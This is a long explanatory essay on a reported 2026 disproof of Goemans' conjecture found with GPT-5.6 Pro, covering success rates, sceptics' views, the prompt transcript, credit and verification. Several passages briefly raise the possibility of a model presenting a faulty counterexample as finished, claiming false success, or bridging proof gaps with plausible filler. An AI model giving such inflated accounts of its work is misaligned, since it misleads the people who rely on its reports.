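One success doesn't show how often the same method fails, and the claim about "anyone with enough tokens" depends heavily on how many tokens are enough. Before his own result, Rybin had estimated the success rate of an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Pro. In *On LLM Math Capabilities*, a note for mathematicians published on 29 May 2026, he put its chance of solving a minor open problem in one attempt at 0.4 per cent.

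He thought this mostly meant that the model could solve 0.4 per cent of such problems, rather than that it had a 0.4 per cent chance of solving each one, though he wanted more experiments. If he was right, an amateur would do better to try other problems on the list than to keep asking about a favourite one.

Long lists of open problems are now easy to find. In late July the AI company Bespoke Labs gathered 14,865 of them in *ConjectureBench* and invited "anyone, human or model" to pick one. If Rybin's rate held for all of them, a single attempt at each would solve about 59. That estimate is generous, because many of the problems are surely not minor. Some lists are also out of date. West calls his *Open Problems*, an online directory of graph theory questions, "long neglected". It still includes the cycle double cover conjecture, so a model choosing from it could spend hours on a problem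 that has already been solved.

Rybin also estimated the cost of a more serious search. He started with $1.80 for 60,000 tokens of reasoning, then multiplied by 10 for parallel copies, by 20 for rounds of writing and checking, and by 10 for different research directions. He gave the total as $360, but those factors give $3,600, which is still small next to a researcher's salary.

OpenAI's own figures are of the same order. On 1 August it released solutions to ten problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and put the cost of each below $2,000. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. If one attempt in ten succeeded, each solution would have cost about $20,000, including failed attempts. Bloom had likewise complained in July that AI companies attack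 many problems at once and report only the successes.

A low success rate is much less of an obstacle to a company that can afford thousands of attempts than to one person spending an evening with ChatGPT. Zucker expected people to drop out of the process altogether. He reasoned that since Hempstead's model had chosen its own problem, a program could write the prompts too. The resulting algorithms would improve the models, which would then find better algorithms.

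His evidence was AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found a way to multiply 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49, and also sped up a routine used in training Google's Gemini models. The second result feeds back into AI, but Rybin's network doesn't, at least directly, because it rules out a guarantee without providing a faster method. Refuting more conjectures would not be enough to start the loop Zucker described, which requires models to solve problems about computing itself.

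## The view that one small counterexample says little about mathematical ability

A reader can accept every number in Rybin's post and still be unimpressed, because the network has seven points and eight possible routings, and finding one small object says little about mathematical ability. The mathematicians who made this case most clearly in 2026 were discussing two other AI disproofs, of the unit distance conjecture in May and of the Jacobian conjecture in July. Some of what they said applies better to Rybin's network than to those results.

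### One case against infinitely many

A disproof can be a single case that anyone can check, while a proof has to cover all cases at once.

Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, relied on this difference when Mashable asked him about the Jacobian counterexample, which Alpöge posted on 20 July. The counterexample hadn't changed his view of what AI can do, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. He said it "tells us essentially nothing" except that there are a lot of polynomials, which machines can check more easily than people can. Blumberg is part of a project that tests AI on research mathematics, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*.

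He also compared the counterexample to a tablet that Moses brings down from the mountain with only the words "Cancer can be cured" on it. People would want to learn something from the answer. Smithsonian Magazine, which reports the comparison, also quotes Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London, who called the result "a pretty big deal". It settles the question only in three or more dimensions, though, so the conjecture could still be true in two.

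The search was harder than Blumberg's remark about polynomials suggests, though. Alpöge's map turns three numbers into three new ones, using polynomials of degree up to 7 (the degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term). A polynomial of that degree in three variables can have 120 terms, so the map has 360 coefficients. If each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would still be more than 10^171 maps, and Alpöge's has coefficients as large as 12. No computer could go through them all, so Claude must have narrowed the search a great deal. The map also had to meet the strict condition that its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space around a point, is the same non-zero number everywhere (in this case −2).

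Rybin's network fits Blumberg's description much better. Someone could have tried every network with one source, three junctions, three terminals and nine links. If the junctions come in a fixed order and no link leaves a terminal, there are 48,620 ways to place the links. Allowing every whole-number demand up to 15, with each demand divided in whole units between two paths, gives at most about 56 billion cases in all. The search wouldn't have to include prices, since Salazar and Skutella's version of the conjecture leaves them out. A program that tested 100,000 cases a second would finish in about a week.

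Nobody knew in advance that seven points would be enough. But matching a week of blind computing is not a demanding test, so finding this particular network is weak evidence of deep mathematical ability.

### The unit distance disproof

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, made a more careful version of the argument about the unit distance conjecture.

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart give n − 1 pairs in a row and about 2n in a square grid. Reducing the grid spacing to 1/5 gives about 6n pairs, because every point away from the edge then has twelve others at distance 1. Four lie along the grid lines, and eight lie on a slant because 3² + 4² = 5². Erdős chose the spacing so that points have more and more others at distance 1 as the grid grows, and reached n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where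 C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero, so the total grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014.

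Bloom gave his reaction in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), which he wrote with Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and six other mathematicians. He thought a proof of the conjecture would have been "truly incredible". The disproof still surprised him very much, but a little less once he learned that it was a counterexample, and even less when he saw that it extended Erdős's grid.

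Gowers, a Fields medalist, had misheard the news and spent an evening believing that AI had proved the conjecture. He wondered whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he learned that it was a disproof, which came as "a big relief". He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky, though he said he didn't know that this had happened.

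The unit distance conjecture is about how fast a number grows, so it can't be refuted by a single set of points that anyone could check. The model had to describe an infinite family of arrangements and prove that they all work. Gowers was actually reassured because the disproof seemed to need no major new idea.

Gowers suggested measuring this by imagining giving an expert hints until the expert can finish the proof alone. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, where 2^k is the number of possible hints of that length. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. He guessed that the full list of hints would be fairly short, and much shorter than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture, which combined several surprising ideas.

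By this measure, Rybin's network was presumably even easier to find. A specialist with a computer might have needed only two hints: to look for a counterexample, which Rybin's prompt included, and to try three terminals with two paths each.

Jacob Tsimerman, another of Bloom's co-authors, warned that it is always tempting to call a proof obvious once it is finished. He wrote that he had briefly tried to build a counterexample himself and failed. Sawin explained why people might miss the model's approach. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi in which a and b are whole and i is the square root of −1. The natural next step is to pick a richer number system and take larger and larger pieces of it. This gives Erdős's old bound whichever system one picks, so the calculation doesn't suggest that changing the system would help. The model instead kept the size limit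 fixed and used a series of increasingly complicated systems.

Within a week, human researchers had adapted the result's main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. A counterexample can therefore teach mathematicians a good deal, whatever one thinks of the Jacobian map or Rybin's network.

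### Successes without failures

Bloom's complaint that AI companies report only their successes also matters when judging the models' skill. A model that attempts many problems and solves one may simply have found an easy one, so that success is little evidence of mathematical ability.

The unit distance disproof came from a similar search. OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and its announcement doesn't give the size of the collection or the number of failures. Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for the company, said that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far had come from trawling through entire problem lists. In Hulick's *How AI solved an open math problem*, Bloom says that AI is most useful when it explores "a thousand dead ends" to find the occasional connection that people have missed.

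Companies can also count successes wrongly. In 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians puzzled over a famous problem for 80 years* recounts that the model had found solutions that other people had already published. Bloom's website listed the problems as open, but that only meant Bloom didn't know of a solution.

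Published failure counts are rare. One exception is Shouqiao Wang's work on Erdős problems, with six solved in 13 attempts. That is 46 per cent, but with so few attempts the true rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 70 per cent. The best model had a similar success rate on the second batch of First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems for testing AI, solving six or seven of them, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026).

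Both rates are about a hundred times Rybin's estimate of 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 Pro on minor open problems. Both the models and the problems differ. First Proof's questions are a test, and Erdős left hundreds of problems that vary widely in difficulty. A success rate therefore means little without a description of the problems attempted.

A low success rate also doesn't prove that a success was luck. The Next Web reports that, according to OpenAI researcher Aaron Lou, an internal version of the company's Codex independently found essentially the same Jacobian counterexample. Two companies' models are unlikely to have found the same map by chance. The car-door comparison also works only if the door was unlocked, meaning that the problem was easy and people hadn't seriously tried it.

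### Had anyone tried?

Many old problems have had little attention. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on Bloom's website went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some of these had been solved years earlier. Bloom hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of hard ones. Goemans' conjecture was known mainly to specialists, so it might have been a similarly obscure problem.

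Mathematicians can also start to think less of a problem after a machine has solved it. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London described a colleague's reaction to the Jacobian result as the denial phase of grief. Buzzard had once spent a week working hard on the problem himself, but he didn't tell the colleague.

For Goemans' conjecture, the published record is good enough to test the idea. Nine months before Rybin's post, Swamy and colleagues wrote of "extensive work on the topic" and listed the main results:

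- Skutella proved the conjecture for demands in which the smaller of any two divides the larger, and later proved a stronger version for the same demands with Morell.
- Traub, Vargas Koch and Zenklusen proved a weaker version for networks that one can draw without crossing lines. It allows each link to take up to 2D more than its fractional load.
- Majthoub Almoghrabi, Skutella and Warode proved a stronger version for series-parallel networks, which one builds by joining links end to end or side by side.

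Rybin's network falls just outside these results. Its demands are 15, 10 and 15, and 10 doesn't divide 15. It isn't series-parallel. It can be drawn without crossings, but the theorem for such networks allows 30 extra units on a link, while Goemans's conjecture allows only 15.

Capable people worked on the conjecture for a quarter of a century, so it had not survived through neglect, though there were not many of them and the same few names recur. Their published work tried to show that the conjecture, or something like it, was true, and every result on the list proves a special case or a weaker version. Swamy and colleagues thought that even proving a version with some larger fixed multiple of D would be "a breakthrough in the field".

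Bloom's explanation of the unit distance problem also applies here. He said that finding that counterexample would have required a person, among other things, to try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed. Rybin did try to disprove Goemans' conjecture, and said that his weeks on it had gone "in both directions, proof and disproof". One person's weeks of work are weak evidence against the claim that anybody who looked for a counterexample would have found one. The fairest version of the sceptics' point is that many people had tried to prove the conjecture and few had tried to disprove it.

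### What the autumn's results changed

In the summer of 2026 it was reasonable to think that AI was mainly good at counterexamples. It had used them to disprove the unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture and Goemans' conjecture. *The month AI conquered math*, in The Algorithmic Bridge, adds a claimed disproof of the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture, announced on 30 July. The proof of the cycle double cover conjecture was the conspicuous exception.

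*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) divided AI's results that August into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. It called both "relatively low-hanging fruit" because none of the results had required an extensive new theory. A month earlier, Buzzard had told Roytburg that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible-sounding filler.

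That limit lasted less than three months. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, including a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The new proof, which has been checked in Lean, shows that none has a real part above 7/8. The mathematician Tim Santens had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction", according to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). On 20 November Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself.

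Counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results in two counts. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found 78 in OpenAI's October release, or 21 per cent. In December, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, looked at the 300 open problems that papers mention most often and found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

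If AI were mainly good at finding counterexamples, they should make up a much larger share of its results than of human results, but their share is slightly smaller. The two counts probably overlap, because both likely include the October results, and neither measures how hard each result was. They still refute the first argument as a claim about AI in general. Blumberg may have been right that he could learn little from the Jacobian map alone, but the models were not limited to disproofs.

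Whether a result is negative isn't a reliable guide to its importance either. In September AI solved one of the six mathematics problems that carry a million-dollar prize, and the answer was negative. The equations of fluid motion turned out to be "fundamentally flawed", in the words of Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. A mathematician compared the result to Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov.

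Schneier's point about new theory has held up better. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that two of OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions, to very different problems, both use a trick from his own work. This stunned Sauer, but it is also exactly what Schneier meant by a new use of a known technique. Leech and colleagues note that even the 199-page zeta paper, which proves a new sieve, describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A sceptic can still say that AI recombines ideas more readily than it builds theories, though much good human mathematics also recombines ideas.

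The argument that AI solved a problem only because people had neglected it doesn't extend far beyond individual cases. djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them, so the top 300 are hardly obscure, and AI's successes among them can't all be on problems that nobody had tried.

The strongest complaint is that failures go unreported. Leech and colleagues put OpenAI's October results at 372 successes out of about 4,000 problems posed, or 9 per cent, whereas an earlier company announcement had given a rate of 45 per cent. Even a model that could write the zeta proof failed in most attempts. Rybin's result has no comparable success rate, because nobody knows how many people had tried Goemans' conjecture on a model before him without success.

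## What Rybin did and what the model did

Nobody knows how often ChatGPT would fail on Goemans' conjecture, but its one known success is unusually well documented because Rybin published the conversation along with the network. Commenters on his LinkedIn post asked which ideas ChatGPT had used to build the network and why nobody had found such a small example before. Ge and colleagues later went through the conversation round by round to answer questions like these.

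### The four messages

Rybin's first message, as Zucker transcribed it, began "Construct a counterexample to general (non-planar) case of Dinitz Garg Goemans conjecture". He added that the model "should do a breakthrough" and that the counterexample should be structured. His second message was "please continue research and find a complete unconditional counterexample". In the third, he asked the model to continue the search and "Have a clear strategy obtained from deeper understanding of the problem structure". The last was "it's enough of partial results. let's finish with a complete unconditional counterexample".

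The messages total 58 words, 36 of them in the three that told the model to keep going. The word "breakthrough" is in the opening message, so Life.ru was wrong to place it after an initial failure. GPT-5.6 Pro spent about 5 hours and 24 minutes reasoning.

| Round | Words Rybin typed | Reasoning time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 53 minutes | Thousands of tests, no counterexample |
| 2 | 9 | 89 minutes | Partial results |
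| 3 | 15 | 94 minutes | Partial results |
| 4 | 12 | 88 minutes | The seven-vertex network |

The only technical hint in the messages is "non-planar", but Afrasyab showed that the network the model eventually returned is planar, meaning that one can draw it without any links crossing. Each terminal touches only two links, so one can remove the terminal and merge its two links into one. This leaves s, u, v and w, each joined to the other three, which one can draw as a triangle with the fourth point in the middle. Putting the terminals back on their links creates no crossings.

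Rybin may have meant only that the network didn't have to be planar, since specialists had already proved a weaker version of the conjecture for planar networks. But taken literally, the word would have ruled out the network the model found, so the network's shape can't have come from the messages.

### Three rounds without a counterexample

In the first round, the model tried to build a counterexample out of modules. Each module was a small piece of network meant to prevent shipments from using particular paths together. The model then joined the modules into a complete network and tested it.

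The test was exact and did not require guessing prices. The model fixed a fractional flow, considered all the admissible unsplittable flows in the same network, and checked whether the fractional flow was a weighted average of them. By Salazar and Skutella's version of the conjecture, any fractional flow that is not such an average gives a counterexample for some set of prices.

The model reported testing 7,248 small layered networks and 378 larger random ones without finding a counterexample. In a layered network, the points usually form rows, and every link runs from one row to the next. If the model meant the word this way, the 7,248 tests couldn't have included Rybin's network, because its costly path from the source to t1 has one link and its free path has three.

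The model ran into trouble when it joined its modules together. Suppose apples are meant to reach their shop by a toll road that leads to a junction, and bananas are meant to reach the same junction by a free road. In the joined network, the apples can take the free road to the junction and go on to their shop without paying. Load limits often fail to stop such hybrid paths, because a link that carries no other shipment always has room for a whole one. Once the model included the hybrid paths, its apparent counterexamples disappeared.

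Afrasyab, who built other networks on the same principle as Rybin's, says the central difficulty is that a proof has to cover every path the links allow, including paths that join the beginning of one route to the end of another. Rybin's network avoids this problem because its junctions lie in a single line, each junction can be reached in only one way, and every link that leaves the line goes straight to a terminal. Each terminal has two incoming links, so only two paths lead to it.

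In the second and third rounds the model began to explain its failures, including why a construction based on two "anchor" terminals had not worked. It also established that a counterexample can't have all its demands equal, whatever the shape of the network.

A counterexample cannot have equal demands. If every shop needs 10 crates, the planner can count in containers of 10. The planner sets a limit for each link by rounding its load in the split plan up to a whole number of containers, so the limit is less than one container above the load. The split plan respects these limits, so the cheapest plan that respects them costs no more than the split plan. By a classical theorem, when the demands and limits are whole numbers, one of the cheapest plans uses only whole containers. Each shop then gets its one container along a single path, so this plan is unsplittable and admissible.

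The argument fails when the demands are 15 and 10. Containers of 5 would divide both amounts evenly, but a shipment of 15 would fill three containers, which might take different routes.

Skutella had already proved the conjecture for divisible demands, and equal demands are the simplest case of these, so the finding was not new. Rybin had spent weeks on the problem and may well have known this, but he didn't tell the model.

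The model did at least report that its tests had found nothing and that its own construction had failed. Rybin's complaint about "partial results" confirms that he still had no counterexample after 236 minutes of reasoning. If the model had presented one of its faulty networks as finished, Rybin would have had to find the hidden path himself.

### The last 88 minutes

The seven-vertex network appeared in the fourth round, and the public record doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Ge and colleagues suggest that repeated failure had left few possible shapes, but they offer this only as a plausible interpretation. The model could also have adapted an existing technique. Afrasyab calls using shared capacities to make choices conflict "a familiar modelling pattern", and Rybin's network uses it three times.

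The next step is much clearer. The model treated t1 and t3 alike, which left only three numbers to choose while still allowing unequal demands. It set the demands of t1 and t3 to 1 and the demand of t2 to β, which is at most 1. A share r of the goods for t1, and the same share for t3, would take the free path, along with a share q of the goods for t2. The model then gave three conditions that together produce a counterexample:

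- β(1 − q) > r, so that t2 can't use its free path together with either of the other terminals.
- 2r + βq < 1, so that t1 and t3 can't both use theirs.
- 2r + q > 1, so that the split plan moves more than one whole shipment's worth of goods onto free paths.

The first condition comes from comparing loads. If t1 and t2 both take their free paths, they put 1 + β on the link s → u. Their goods contribute r + βq to the link's fractional load, which the actual load may exceed by at most 1. The goods for t3 cross the link in any case, so they make no difference. The link is therefore overloaded if 1 + β > r + βq + 1, which simplifies to the condition above. The same comparison on v → w rules out t2 and t3 both taking their free paths.

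Rybin's network has β = 2/3, r = 1/3 and q = 2/5. With these values the conditions become 2/5 > 1/3, 14/15 < 1 and 16/15 > 1. Multiplying the amounts by 15 gives demands of 15, 10 and 15, and 15 is the smallest multiplier that makes every demand and flow a whole number.

Suitable numbers are easy to find once these conditions are known. Random values of β, q and r between 0 and 1 satisfy all three about once in 70 tries. Ge and colleagues also proved that, in this symmetrical case, only values that meet all three conditions give a counterexample.

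The model assigned the prices without giving its reasons. It made six links free and set the other three prices so that sending any shipment whole along its costly path would cost the same amount, which is 30 in the final network. Equal costs were a good choice because an admissible plan has to send at least two shipments along costly paths, and every pair then costs the same. Ge and colleagues proved that if any prices work on this network, equal costs do too. The model may have relied on that result, or it may just have tried the simplest option first.

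### Between blind search and theory

Ge and colleagues place the search between blind enumeration and a construction guided by theory. They write that the search "remained much closer to brute-force exploration" when the model was choosing the shape of the network. Once the model had the shape, it worked mostly with algebra. They think a person could have carried out each step but would have found it much harder to keep going through so many failures.

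This seems a fair description of the published record, but the theoretical end of their scale is their own method, which they developed by working backwards from Rybin's network. Nobody had that method in July, so the model can't be faulted much for not using it. The judgement about the shape also depends on the step missing from the record. If the model had a good reason to try a single line of junctions, its search was more theoretical than it looks.

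Ge and colleagues also estimated how rare counterexamples are once the right network is known. They kept Rybin's nine links and allowed costs only on the three that already had them. Everything else could vary, including the sizes of the demands, which terminal has which demand, how each shipment is split between its two paths, and the relative costs of the three costly paths. They rescaled so that the largest demand was 1 and the three costs added up to 1. The possible choices then form a space with a finite volume, and the conjecture fails in about 1/1,200,000 of it.

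The costs account for part of this rarity. With Rybin's demands and split, Ge and colleagues' formula gives a counterexample for only about 1 in 220 of the ways to divide the total cost among the three costly paths. The model avoided that search by making the costs equal. It also made two terminals alike, and 1 in 70 random choices on the same network meet its conditions. The figure of 1 in 1.2 million therefore measures how often a purely random search would succeed, and a couple of simple ideas improve those odds enormously.

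The conjecture's long survival can't be explained just by the fact that 1 in 1.2 million random choices of numbers gives a counterexample. A computer can test each choice by comparing eight routings. If it tested 100,000 random choices a second, it would find a counterexample in about 12 seconds on average.

The 1-in-1.2-million figure also leaves out the search for the network's shape. Ge and colleagues count 2^21 ways to link seven points, or about two million, even if the points come in a fixed order and links only run forwards. But a computer could search networks of Rybin's size, with small whole-number demands, in about a week, so calling a brute-force search "almost impossible", as they do, goes too far for networks that small. The description is fairer if the search also has to cover larger networks.

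### What Rybin contributed

The messages contain no method for building a network, so Rybin's contribution was what he asked for and how he responded to the answers.

Rybin chose the problem, and Zucker thinks Rybin's background helped him choose it. It was a good choice for a model because specialists cared about the conjecture and anyone could check a small counterexample with arithmetic. Rybin had no way of knowing, though, that a small one existed.

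He also asked for a disproof, whereas most published work had aimed at a proof. Ge and colleagues point out that while nobody knew whether the conjecture was true, a few failed constructions could easily have persuaded researchers to stop looking for a counterexample. Rybin wrote as though one certainly existed, but he was guessing, since he had spent weeks trying both to prove and to disprove the conjecture without settling it. If the conjecture had been true, the same four messages would have produced five more hours of partial results or a false claim of success. Asking for a counterexample took no skill, but it was probably the most useful part of the messages.

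Rybin then kept asking the model to continue. After the first answer he had a list of failed tests, and after the third he had some partial theory. Most people would have given up by then, but asking again takes patience rather than expertise, and a program could have sent most of the same messages. OpenAI had built the same insistence on continuing into its prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture.

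Rybin's third message was the only follow-up that asked the model to work differently. The model produced some theory around that time, but Ge and colleagues describe the second and third rounds together, so it is unclear how much of the theory came before he asked for any. The model produced the network one message later.

Finally, Rybin had to recognise a valid counterexample. This was easy in the fourth round. It may have been harder earlier, since his repeated request for an "unconditional" counterexample suggests that the model had offered constructions that depended on something unproved. Someone who didn't know the subject might have announced one of those.

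### Who should get the credit

Specialists attach Rybin's name to the network but differ in how they describe ChatGPT's part. Ge and colleagues call it both "Rybin's counterexample" and "ChatGPT-generated". Afrasyab credits Rybin with the announcement and writes that the example came from a shared GPT-5.6 Pro session. His bibliography lists Rybin as the author of both the post and the transcript.

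Ramos and colleagues say only that Rybin announced the counterexample. They disclose that they used AI themselves for "proof engineering", the work of formalizing the argument in Isabelle, but they don't mention that an AI model found the network. Readers who know the result only from their entry would naturally assume that Rybin found the counterexample himself.

Ivanisvili and Xie's *Counterexample to Majority Optimality in NICD with Erasures*, which also presents a small counterexample, is clearer about who did what. They say at the start of the abstract that they asked GPT-5 Pro to look for counterexamples in a public list of open problems. After several numerical experiments, the model suggested a function of five bits that does better than majority vote on a question about how much information survives when some of the bits are erased. Ivanisvili and Xie then checked the calculation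 by hand and put their own names on the note.

Rybin gave readers much the same information when he linked to the conversation in his post. Judging by the conversation, GPT-5.6 Pro constructed the counterexample, while Rybin chose the question, guessed the answer and kept prompting the model. The Russian headlines, in which a mathematician disproved the conjecture with ChatGPT's help, reverse their roles in the construction. But a credit line that named only the model, like the one OpenAI gave its cycle double cover proof, would omit the person who decided that this conjecture was worth attacking and probably false.

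Ge and colleagues recommend that AI work quickly through many cases and that people turn the results into general principles. This fits their own paper better than Rybin's conversation, where the model ran the tests, drew the general lesson about equal demands and wrote down the conditions for a counterexample. People supplied a broader theory only afterwards.

Sending GPT-5.6 Pro the same four messages in many fresh conversations and counting the successes could show how much Rybin's part mattered. If most runs succeeded, almost anyone who had thought to ask would have got the network, but if only one in fifty did, luck played a large part. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Ge and colleagues did open fresh conversations, but they used different prompts and the conjecture had already been disproved. It is also unclear whether the published conversation was Rybin's first attempt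 with the model.

Changing the messages would help separate Rybin's contributions. One set of runs could replace his last three messages with the single word "continue" to see whether their wording mattered. Another could ask the model to settle the conjecture without mentioning a counterexample, which would test the value of his bet. The model would need to work without internet access because the answer is now online. Newer models may also have learned it in training.

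A few runs would not be enough, however. Even if the true success rate were one in four, ten runs would all fail about 6 per cent of the time.

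## Whether the result can be trusted, and the comparison with the Four Colour Theorem

Nobody knows how GPT-5.6 Pro arrived at the shape of its network, but that doesn't affect whether the network disproves Goemans' conjecture. Several outlets still treated the result as provisional in July 2026.

Life.ru noted that the result had not had full peer review or formal verification, in which a program checks every step of a proof. PCWPlus added that the network had not appeared in a peer-reviewed paper. DataCamp, which teaches data science online, called the news a claim and "not yet a theorem".

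Rybin's disproof has eight cases, and each takes a minute or two to check. Caution is still sensible with famous conjectures. Monash Lens reports that two celebrated twentieth-century mathematicians, Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, both claimed proofs of the Jacobian conjecture in which other people found subtle errors. Those arguments were long, though, and a reader can miss one bad step among hundreds of good ones.

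Peer review would have added little to that. A referee checking whether the conjecture was false would have done the same sums as any other reader. Referees also judge whether a result is new and interesting, but that doesn't affect whether the conjecture is true. The statement "Goemans' conjecture is false" was already a theorem, with a proof that fits in a paragraph, so DataCamp's phrase makes most sense as a description of what a writer could confirm from other people that week.

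### Why 54 against 60 proves nothing by itself

DataCamp also explained the idea with a substitute example, in which splitting the shipments costs 54 and keeping them whole costs 60. The example doesn't disprove the conjecture until somebody draws a real network for it and counts every path, even though its gap is wider than the one between Rybin's 58 and 60.

Totals like these are easy to produce. Suppose three shipments would each cost 30 by a toll road and nothing by a free road. A plan that splits each shipment and sends 40 per cent of it by the free road costs 3 × 18 = 54. If only one whole shipment may use the free road, at least two must take the toll road, so the cheapest whole-shipment plan costs 60.

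This depends entirely on the rule, and Goemans' conjecture doesn't allow anyone to impose such rules. The only restrictions are the load limits, which follow from the demands and the split plan. A counterexample therefore requires a network whose load limits have the same effect as the rule.

Rybin's nine links can't do it with those percentages, whatever the demands are. Suppose the largest demand is 10. To stop t1 and t3 from both travelling free, t2's demand has to be below 5, because 40 per cent of t2's goods cross the same link in the split plan and raise its limit. But to stop t1 and t2 from both travelling free, their demands have to add up to more than 16⅔, and they add up to less than 15 if t1's is at most 10 and t2's is below 5. Some other network might work, but somebody would have to produce it.

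Drawing a network isn't enough either, because it may contain paths that its designer overlooked. Suppose Rybin's network had one more free link, directly from s to v, which the split plan doesn't use. The split plan would still cost 58. But the new link could carry up to 15 units, so t1's whole shipment could take it and leave the original free route to t2 or t3. Two shipments would then travel free, and the cheapest admissible plan would cost 30.

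Someone who drew that larger network but listed only the original six paths would still wrongly report 58 against 60. GPT-5.6 Pro's early attempts failed in much the same way.

### The checks

Rybin's network has no such hidden path, so a reader who goes through the eight routings with a pencil has covered everything.

Afrasyab's program does the same job but works out the paths itself, so it doesn't rely on somebody else's list. Its exact arithmetic is more a precaution than a necessity, since Rybin's numbers are all integers and the closest comparisons differ by a full unit.

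A checking program can itself be faulty and, for example, accept every input. To guard against this, Afrasyab took a larger network of his own, with 59,049 routings, and altered it in several ways that should have made it fail the check, including adding a bypass and creating a low-cost hybrid route. The program rejected the altered versions.

His paper is dated 27 July but seems to have appeared online only in September, so journalists in July probably couldn't have cited it, though they could have done the arithmetic themselves.

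Afrasyab writes that the disproof follows from the finite example and the audit, "not from the authority or eventual status of the announcement". He is right. He worked from a copy of Rybin's network, and because that copy passed the check, it is a counterexample even if it differs from the original. A copying error would only have put the credit for the disproof in doubt.

In November Ge and colleagues used a short argument on paper, based on the pairs of free paths, to reach the same minimum of 60 as the exhaustive computer listing of routings. They have since produced counterexamples on other networks, so the conjecture would still be false even if everyone had misread Rybin's counterexample.

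Ramos and colleagues have now also provided the formal verification that Life.ru found lacking, with a proof in Isabelle. AI helped them write it, but this is no reason to trust it less, since Isabelle checks each step whoever wrote it.

A proof checker can't determine whether the formal statement matches the conjecture people care about. Spencer explained this in July, when he covered OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. The company had published a Lean version, and he wrote that this reduces the job from "check every step" to "check the fine print".

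For Goemans' conjecture the fine print is short, and Ramos and colleagues covered both versions of the load condition.

### Who compared AI results with the Four Colour Theorem

People arguing about whether to trust computers in mathematics usually cite the Four Colour Theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with a computer checking a long list of cases. The comparison would have been natural for journalists in July, but none of the explainers published about Rybin's network seems to have made it. Spencer and Monash Lens, who wrote for Australian readers about that month's other AI results, don't mention the theorem either.

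The comparison did appear in September, in two blog posts about AI and mathematics more generally. Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, was responding to OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid motion, which settled one of the million-dollar problems. He pointed out that the mainframe of 1976 "did not generate the proof" and only ran the program that Appel, Haken and their programmer John Koch had given it. He didn't think the new result was entirely different. He wrote that OpenAI's team had used computers for higher-level tasks and programmed them less directly, "but still machines do what they are told to do".

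Two days later, Lemire (2026), who specialises in software performance, published *The four-colour theorem was only the start*, in which he treats the theorem as the beginning of a longer development. He begins with an open letter from influential mathematicians unhappy with OpenAI, and with the question of whether a very smart 17-year-old would still choose to study mathematics. He is concerned there with how AI affects the mathematical community, whereas Cook is concerned with what the computer contributes to a proof.

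Neither Cook nor Lemire was writing about Rybin. Whether the comparison fits his network depends on what Appel and Haken did.

### What the computer did in 1976

The Four Colour Theorem is that any map on which every country is in one piece can be coloured with at most four colours so that no two countries sharing a stretch of border have the same colour. Francis Guthrie wondered in 1852 whether this was true, after colouring a map of English counties.

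Colouring the countries one after another doesn't prove the theorem, because the process can get stuck. Naru News' *What is the four color theorem?* (2026) gives the example of a country whose five neighbours already use all four colours. Someone then has to change earlier choices, and it isn't obvious that this will always work.

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument that four colours are enough for every map. He supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest of them. If a country is removed from that map, four colours are enough for the rest. Kempe tried to show that the country can always be put back without using a fifth colour, after recolouring some of the others. The map would then not have needed five colours, and this contradiction would prove the theorem.

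Every map has at least one country with five neighbours or fewer, so Kempe only had to deal with countries like that. If the country has at most three neighbours, a colour is left over for it. Four neighbours take more work. Suppose they are red, green, blue and yellow, in that order around the country. Kempe started from the red neighbour and looked at the connected patch of red and blue countries it belongs to:

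- If the patch doesn't reach the blue neighbour, he swapped red and blue throughout the patch. The red neighbour becomes blue, and red is free for the missing country.
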